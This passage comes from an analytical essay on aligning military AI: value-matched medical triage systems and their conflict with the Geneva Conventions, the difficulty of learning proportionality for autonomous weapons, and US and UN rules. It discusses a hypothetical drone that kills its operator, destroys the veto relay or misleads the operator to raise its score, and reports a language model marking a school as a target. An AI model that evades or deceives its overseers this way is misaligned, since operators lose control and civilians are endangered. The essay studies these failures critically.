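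Suppose a medic scores 0.6 on affiliation focus, on a scale from 0 to 1. The language model rates treating a soldier from the medic's unit first at 0.9, and treating one from another unit first at 0.1. The first rating is closer to the medic's score (a distance of 0.3 rather than 0.5), so the system treats the medic's comrade first. If every case had the same two ratings, it would do so every time, although the medic has only a moderate tendency to favour the unit. If an option shows less favouritism than the medic's profile, the formula can also rank it below an option that shows more, which a reward that penalises favouritism would not do.

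### How the programme tested trust

The evaluation team recruited 75 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. The results cover 64 of the 75. Each participant first answered questions that measured the attributes. The team then showed the participant decisions made by three AI systems: one with the available profile most like the participant's, one with the profile least like it, and a baseline with no profile. Participants rated their trust in each system.

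The team calculated an alignment score from the participant's own answers and each system's decisions. Its correlation with trust was 0.22 when the systems matched a single attribute and 0.23 when they matched several. Both results were statistically significant. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that it accounts for:

0.22² ≈ 0.05

Alignment therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. If both scores followed bell curves, the better aligned of two randomly chosen systems would receive the higher trust rating about 57% of the time. The test also included systems chosen to differ as much as possible from the participant, which tends to increase a correlation, so the relationship could be weaker among systems that an army might seriously consider using.

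Participants also chose which of two systems they would rather delegate to, and "delegators" chose the aligned system over the baseline 85% of the time. This can be consistent with the low correlation, because a direct comparison removes differences in how generously people rate everything. McVay and colleagues give the figure only for delegators and don't state how many of the 64 participants were delegators. The choice was also forced, so it doesn't show that a medic would hand a decision to either system.

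Kitware gives two accounts of the programme's goal, which blur the distinction between preferring a system and delegating decisions to it. In one, the goal is to raise the preference for aligned systems over baseline ones from 60% to 85%. In the other, it is to raise the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI by the same amount. The forced choices are evidence of the preference, but they don't measure the proportion of decisions that medics would delegate.

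McVay and colleagues also report that the aligned systems matched their target profiles significantly better than the baseline on all four attributes, and that this held for several language models. In virtual reality, the attribute scores predicted parts of participants' behaviour, such as the order in which they treated patients. This helps answer the objection that people may not act as their answers suggest, but the slides give no figures for how well the scores predicted behaviour.

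Much of this account comes from the programme's own contractors. McVay, who leads the evaluation team, works for the contractor CACI, and two of the eight researchers named on the slides work for Kitware. The slides list no conflicts of interest. Kitware's claim that its systems earned more trust than baseline models appears in articles that also invite readers to become customers. Nothing suggests that the figures are wrong, but an independent team should repeat the test before an army relies on them.

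### When matching a medic is wrong

A system can match a medic's profile perfectly and still make the wrong decision. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to justify treating one patient before another. The rule protects wounded soldiers on every side and forbids treating a comrade with a broken wrist before a stranger who is bleeding to death.

Affiliation focus measures a tendency to do what this rule forbids. Merit focus raises the same problem, because a soldier who caused an accident may need treatment more urgently than its victims. The programme describes its subject as difficult decisions with more than one right answer. Choosing whether to search for more casualties or stay with those already found is such a decision, but choosing between patients is not when one clearly needs help sooner.

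An army can measure favouritism without endorsing it. It could use the scores to find medics who need more training, or set affiliation focus to zero in every system it deploys. But the programme uses trust as its test of success, so if medics who favour their own unit trust a system more when it does the same, the programme will record the system's breach of the Convention as good alignment. The trust results do not include a separate measure of whether the medical decisions were correct.

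None of the four attributes measures medical need. If the language model's ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 depend only on each soldier's unit, the medic with a score of 0.6 would get the same recommendation whether the stranger had a broken wrist or a severed artery. Kitware has added software that predicts which attributes are relevant to a decision. This might prevent some of these errors, but compliance with the Convention would then depend on that prediction.

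A safer design would rank patients by medical urgency first and prevent the profile from changing that order. The medic's preferences could still guide decisions that the law leaves open, such as how long to keep searching. Affiliation and merit should have no weight even when two patients need care equally urgently, because the same article forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality and similar criteria. Testers should include cases where the medic's profile conflicts with medical need, and count how often the system treats the wrong patient first.

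## Judging whether the rules for using force can be learned

Under the law on treating the wounded, medical urgency alone determines who is treated first. The law on attacking people requires several judgements at once, including a comparison of civilian deaths with military advantage, which have no common unit. An autonomous weapon system has to act on those judgements without human input. The US definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. International forums have not agreed on a definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

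Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The weapon doesn't need AI. A missile that circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the source counts as one, but a remotely piloted drone doesn't if its operator chooses every target.

### What the law requires of an attack

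Suppose the army with the supply vehicle also wants a drone that attacks enemy lorries on a road that farmers use. Three rules of international humanitarian law matter most.

Distinction requires the army to direct its attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A lorry can therefore be a lawful target while it carries shells and stop being one when it goes back to carrying grain. The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks. According to *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, these include attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.

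The proportionality rule forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the commander could reasonably have expected beforehand, so an attack that unexpectedly kills no civilians may still have been unlawful.

Precautions are the feasible steps an army must take to spare civilians. It has to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

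### Errors of perception and errors of value

Whether the drone should attack a lorry depends partly on how likely it is that the lorry is military. Call that probability p. It also depends on how the gain from destroying a military lorry, G, compares with the harm of destroying a farmer's, H. Then

expected reward of attacking = pG − (1 − p)H

which is positive only when p is greater than H/(G + H). If H is 9 times G, the drone attacks when p is above 90%. If H is 99 times G, it attacks only above 99%.

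An error of perception makes p wrong. The camera software may put p at 99.5% for a farm lorry with a green tarpaulin, and the drone then attacks under either set of values. An error of value makes the ratio of H to G wrong. The software may correctly put p at 92%, but a drone that has learned a ratio of 9 when its army wanted 99 will attack despite an 8% chance of killing a farmer. *Taming the Killer Robot*, on ethical principles for military AI, also lists fatal misrecognition and unfair decision criteria as separate risks.

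IRL and RLHF address errors in a system's values, but not errors in its perception. Even a drone with perfect values can kill farmers if its camera is too poor to distinguish them from combatants. An army needs better sensors, correctly labelled images and tests in realistic conditions to reduce errors of this kind.

The two errors can be hard to tell apart in the data. Suppose the recorded pilots attacked some doubtful-looking lorries because they had intercepted radio messages from the drivers, but the recordings omit the messages. IRL would fit those attacks by lowering H, and the drone would learn that pilots care little about farmers. When Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in Minab as a target in the Vals AI study, testers also could not tell from the mark alone whether the model had failed to recognise a school or had recognised it and marked it anyway. Testers can separate these explanations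 by asking the model what a building is before asking whether to attack it.

Because H is a penalty, a large enough G can also outweigh it, but the rule of distinction does not allow that trade. An army should therefore write the ban on attacking civilians, and the level of certainty it demands, as constraints.

### The drone that attacked its operator

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem* (Hartridge and Walker-Munro, 2025) introduces lawyers to the difficulty of giving a weapon the right goal. It starts from a story that a US Air Force colonel told at a conference in 2023. An AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and a human operator could veto each strike. The drone "killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," according to the colonel's account, as quoted on the podcast Law and the Future of War.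 In the story, engineers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the vetoes.

News outlets reported this as a real simulation. The colonel later said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, and Hartridge and Walker-Munro treat it as a hypothetical. It is not evidence that any drone has behaved this way, but it illustrates how an objective function, the score that a system tries to maximise, can reward unintended behaviour.

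Suppose the drone finds ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator would veto three of them. The table gives the drone's total under three scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | Obeys the vetoes | Kills the operator | Destroys the tower | Misleads the operator into approving all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for each site destroyed | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 70 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
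| 10 points for each site destroyed with approval | 70 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The deduction in the second row prevents only one way of avoiding the vetoes. Rewarding only approved strikes is much better, because the drone then needs the operator alive and in contact. But the drone can still gain by making doubtful sites look certain, much as the supply vehicle could gain by switching off its rear camera. Hartridge and Walker-Munro likewise warn that apparently simple solutions may not work, and discuss why an intelligent system can pursue a "dumb" goal. Being better at reaching a goal does not improve the goal, so better planning would only lead the drone to attack the tower sooner.

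The drone would do any of this only if it were able to, and if it had found through training or planning that doing so raised its score. That makes the problem hard to test for, because the drone can't attack an operator or a tower that the simulator doesn't include. Real evidence that systems sometimes work against whatever controls their score comes from other cases, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which METR investigated.

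A drone would have less incentive to silence its operator if it learned from the operator's vetoes. If it treated each veto as evidence that a site was not worth destroying, silencing the operator would deprive it of information. This deference weakens, however, as the drone becomes confident in its own judgement of targets.

### Reviewing a weapon that learns

Before adopting a new weapon, states that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Reviewers of an artillery shell can examine a fixed design with measurable effects. The behaviour of a weapon trained by machine learning also depends on its reward, its training data and where it operates, so reviewers would have to examine all three, and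 again after each retraining.

Hartridge and Walker-Munro connect the problem to states' duty to respect humanitarian law and ensure that others respect it, and to human rights law. To meet its duty, an army therefore needs evidence of the objective the weapon actually pursues, and can't rely on the supplier's statement of what the weapon is for.

It is less clear how reliable the weapon must be. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* observes that if a weapon is significantly unreliable or unpredictable, it is hard to see how anyone could adequately direct it at a specific objective. Such a weapon might be unlawful whatever its users intend. The law sets no failure rate at which this happens, and a rate alone wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't measure where the errors fall. Shells scatter around the point of aim, so a commander can protect a village by aiming further away from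 it. But a drone that misidentifies one lorry in a hundred may strike anywhere in its search area, and the commander can limit that harm only by restricting where the drone searches, for how long, and for what.

### Orders that change every day

Benjamin Zeskind, a US Army lawyer, raises more practical objections in the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025), a review of Christian's 2020 book about machine learning. One is that a weapon has to follow the commander's intent, which may change every day even in a low-intensity conflict. The commander may express it in a phone call, an email, a meeting or a formal order, and a single remark may amount to a tactical directive. Zeskind asks how programmers could capture that intent, turn it into code, test it, collect feedback from experts and test again before the intent changed. He also asks what corners an army would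 cut if the programmers couldn't keep up.

This objection is weaker now that engineers can train one policy to take instructions as an input, because a change of intent no longer always requires a new reward function. Language models have taken instructions this way since InstructGPT, and an officer can reset an adjustable penalty in seconds. If the commander orders no strikes within 500 m of a mosque until peace talks end, software can mark that area on the map and check every planned attack against it without any retraining.

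But the drone's software would have to interpret an order to "be careful around the mosque", and it could do so wrongly in ways that nobody notices until the drone attacks. The Vals AI tests also suggest that words are a weak control over language models, since GPT-6 Astra marked targets far more often when researchers gave it a false account of the task. Orders that restrict force should therefore take a form that a separate program can check.

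Zeskind's point about testing also still applies. If 20 orders can each be in force or not, they form about a million combinations. Testers can try only a small share of these, and the drone may handle each of two orders correctly on its own but fail when both apply. An order can also arrive too late or be lost to jamming. The commander therefore needs to set limits on time and area that remain safe if no later order arrives.

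### Failures in training, and data from old wars

Zeskind also argues that if a weapon learns to attack targets on the ground by trial and error, its errors will kill civilians. He takes an example from Christian's book, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to do many things correctly before earning any points. An algorithm that had beaten people at other games never scored in this one, because random play never reached the first reward. Designers could reward the algorithm for staying alive, but it might then stand in a safe place forever.

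A sensible army would have a drone practise in a simulator, where its failures harm nobody, and not on a real road. Potential-based shaping also avoids the loophole that Zeskind describes, because it rewards progress and a player standing still makes none. IRL can learn from existing recordings without new failures by the weapon, although it may need a simulator for planning.

But a simulator depends on its programmers' assumptions about people. They have to decide how frightened civilians behave, how often farmers drive at night and what a surrendering driver does with his hands. A drone can learn to respond perfectly to those simulated people and still misjudge real ones. Field trials can't solve this problem either, since ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 engagements without a failure in realistic conditions. An army can stage some of these with dummy targets and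 actors, but its tests won't include the weapon's first encounters with frightened people in a real war.

Zeskind also argues that a model trained on data predicts well only if the future looks like the past, quoting Christian, who cites the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. A war in the South China Sea would differ from the war in Ukraine, which differs from the earlier campaigns against terrorism. An army could keep updating its data, but Zeskind expects it to be out of date almost every time.

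This objection applies most strongly to learning perception and to direct imitation. New vehicles, camouflage and tactics will make old training images misleading, and a drone that copies pilots will have no example to follow in these new situations. Values should last longer, since soldiers must spare a surrendering enemy in every war.

But the old data may not fully reveal those values. Like the supply driver's record, data from a campaign against small groups in the desert may not show how its commanders would have weighed the use of force in a crowded port. Some of the behaviour it does record may not reflect values at all. Zeskind warns of overimitation, in which a learner copies steps that don't help achieve the goal. Practice varies between theatres, so a weapon might copy a habit from one theatre that commanders in another had already dropped as ineffective. Or the recorded pilots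 may have held back because of peace talks that ended years ago, and IRL would infer a permanent preference from their temporary caution.

### Why proportionality is the hardest rule to learn

Zeskind's remaining objection is that proportionality is hard to quantify. He cites an explanation that states avoided the word "proportionality" in treaties because it might suggest that a precise comparison was possible. Lawyers also refuse to put a percentage on "probable cause" in criminal cases, and he thinks they should be at least as reluctant to set numbers for a machine that kills. Using numbers would commit an army to particular criteria and weights, and the United States has avoided such commitments to keep its legal and operational freedom.

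However, a drone that decides for itself whether an attack is proportionate will accept some levels of civilian harm for a given military advantage and reject others. Its behaviour implies an exchange rate between the two, even if no engineer chose one or wrote it down. A commander who approves an attack expected to kill one civilian and rejects a similar attack expected to kill six also implies a rate. Stating the rate would at least let other people challenge it. The objection to stating one is much stronger if it concerns where the evidence for the rate would come from.

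There are few examples to learn from. International courts have ruled on very few attacks on grounds of proportionality alone, and armies keep most of their own assessments secret. Records of strikes mainly cover approved attacks and contain little about rejected ones. Gao and colleagues found that reward models for a language model were hardly better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. An army could collect 2,000 judgements by asking 20 lawyers to assess 100 invented cases each. But these would show how lawyers in an office respond to written summaries that already state the expected deaths and the expected advantage, and estimating both is much of the work in a real attack.

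The lawyers will also disagree. Suppose an attack on an ammunition store would probably kill four civilians, and five lawyers out of ten consider that excessive. A model of noisily rational choice would fit this split by assigning equal reward to attacking and holding fire. When ten officers split evenly over two supply roads, the vehicle can usually take either. But here half the lawyers believe the attack would be unlawful, so a tie doesn't permit the drone to go ahead. Models that predict a range of judgements, like those by Siththaranjan and colleagues, could detect the disagreement and pass the decision to a person. But people would then decide the hard cases, and the drone only those on which everyone agrees.

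More data can't help when the drone's sensors can't detect the facts that decide the case. Zeskind points out that two attacks that look identical may differ in law because of information that can't be observed on the battlefield. Destroying a bridge may trap an enemy division today but achieve nothing tomorrow, after the division has crossed elsewhere. Suppose commanders judged six attacks on bridges proportionate and four excessive, though all ten produced the same sensor readings. A model that uses only those readings has to give all ten the same answer, so it can be right about at most six. The other four were judged differently because of plans, intelligence and negotiations known at headquarters.

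An army can supply some of those facts by dividing the work. The commander judges the military advantage and sets a limit on civilian harm, and the drone estimates the harm and stays within the limit. For example, the commander might allow attacks on military lorries along one stretch of road between 2 and 4 a.m., provided no other person is within 200 m. The commander has then judged proportionality in advance for a narrow class of attacks, and the drone only has to check that the conditions are met. This works only while the military advantage stays as the commander judged it. If the enemy unit surrenders at 3 a.m., the permission will still allow attacks for another hour, so somebody must be able to withdraw it.

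Precautions are easier to automate than proportionality because they often involve comparing ways of attacking the same target. Suppose the drone can hit a lorry now, beside a market, with three expected civilian deaths, or ten minutes later, on an open road, with 0.1. The military advantage is the same either way, so the drone should wait, and it can decide this without a rule for weighing military advantage against civilian lives. It would need such a rule if waiting carried a 20% chance of losing the lorry, because it would then have to weigh a fifth of the lorry's military value against 2.9 expected civilian deaths.

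### Weapons that refuse to attack

Some people think autonomous weapons could make war less cruel. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has clearly identified its target. He adds that it does not shoot out of fear, anger or revenge, and that it can record what the soldiers around it do. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. He thinks robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. His design includes an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against written constraints and blocks any that fail.

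Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott make a narrower proposal for "minimally just" weapons, which would recognise protected targets, such as a hospital with a red cross on its roof or a soldier who is surrendering, and block attacks on them even when a person gives the order. People would still choose the targets. Building such a weapon doesn't require a theory of proportionality, and if it wrongly identifies a target as protected, the immediate result is that the attack doesn't happen.

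Suppose officers propose 10,000 strikes, and 100 of them would hit protected sites by mistake. Software that recognises 90% of protected sites and wrongly blocks 2% of lawful strikes would stop 90 of the 100 mistakes, along with 198 lawful strikes. Most armies could accept that, especially if officers can review the blocked strikes. The benefit would shrink if officers relied on the software and checked less carefully. If their mistakes rose tenfold to 1,000, the software would let 100 through, and the protected sites would be no safer than they were without it. An enemy could also illegally paint red crosses on ammunition lorries, which would protect them until the officers stopped trusting the software.

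This is the best case for letting a weapon make some decisions independently, and it depends very little on learning values from people. Recognising a hospital is a perception problem, and the rule against bombing one is already written down. IRL and RLHF might help with less explicit signals, for instance by showing which movements experienced soldiers treat as surrender. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that an army may object to a refusal that a supplier built in, so the army would probably have to set these constraints itself.

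### Why the judgement might have to stay human

In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the UK Parliament, Enemark treats it as crucial to ask both whether AI could make ethical decisions within a system and whether it ought to. Better methods could make such decisions possible, but they would not settle whether an army should leave them to a machine.

Taddeo, a philosopher at Oxford, cites work on human dignity by Christof Heyns and Amanda Sharkey among the objections to letting machines decide to kill. On this view, a person who may be killed is owed a decision by someone who can understand what that death means, and a machine can't provide this even if it makes fewer mistakes than a human would. No trial could refute the argument, because it doesn't concern error rates. It applies much more strongly to weapons aimed at people than to those that shoot down incoming missiles.

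Accountability is a more practical reason. If the drone kills a farmer, investigators need to find out why and who should be held responsible. Zeskind notes that the layers of a neural network make it hard to trace how it reached an output, so identifying the cause would be difficult technically as well as legally. An army can make the commander who set the drone's limits responsible, but that is fair only if the commander could roughly foresee what the drone would do within them.

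Critics reply that these arguments compare machines with an ideal soldier. In 2023 the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued that objections to autonomous weapons assume a person who sees accurately, reasons well and isn't carried away by emotion, whereas psychology shows that people in combat are often nothing like this. His article drew a symposium of responses, including *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). Heller's point weakens any claim that human judgement protects civilians simply because it is human, but it doesn't show that a machine would judge proportionality better. Researchers would struggle to score that comparison because so few proportionality questions have agreed answers.

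Until that changes, it is sensible to let machines refuse attacks and compare precautions, while people make the proportionality judgement for a limited area and time. Christian's book recommends that systems avoid irreversible actions when they are uncertain, and Zeskind wants the United States to apply this to air-to-ground weapons. Stopping the supply vehicle could itself be dangerous, but a drone hunting lorries can usually hold fire, which is almost always easier to put right than a strike.

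### What the rules now require

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. The department issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

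Tests must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the area and time that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further input. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the army must test the weapon again. The army could hardly retest a drone that updated its reward after every correction from an officer, so it would have to collect the corrections, retrain the drone occasionally and test each new version.

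Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapon System directive* reports that senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and deployment. Some defensive systems that people supervise are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

These requirements may change soon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* criticised the interchangeable use of terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Coverage of a hearing in mid-September, after the deadline, still cited the 2023 rule on human judgement.

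The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true because the doctrine's chapter concerns the future.

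Keeping a human in the loop protects civilians only if that person can find mistakes. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at the September hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) doubted whether human approval was enough, because people also need the time and information to challenge what the AI proposes. Suppose six officers each spend ten hours a day checking targets. They have 12 minutes for each target if there are 300 a day, and three minutes if there are 1,200. Three minutes may be enough to compare an image with a map, but not to discover that the map is old and the building is now a school.

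The Pentagon's own oversight of AI is also thin. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which the congressional watchdog published on 14 October 2026, says the department reported 378 uses of AI. GAO surveyed officials about ten of them, including software that identifies targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects continuously after deployment.

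Ten selected projects can't represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. Identifying risks is also part of a careful team's job. The three "don't know" answers are more troubling, because an army would need monitoring to notice that a learned system had started to fail in new conditions. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and the director of the review said they were not rules.

The office responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, and that its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and on the council's duties but had not carried them out by 22 October. In January,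 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

The November 2026 review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave governments two years to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons. The conference did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).
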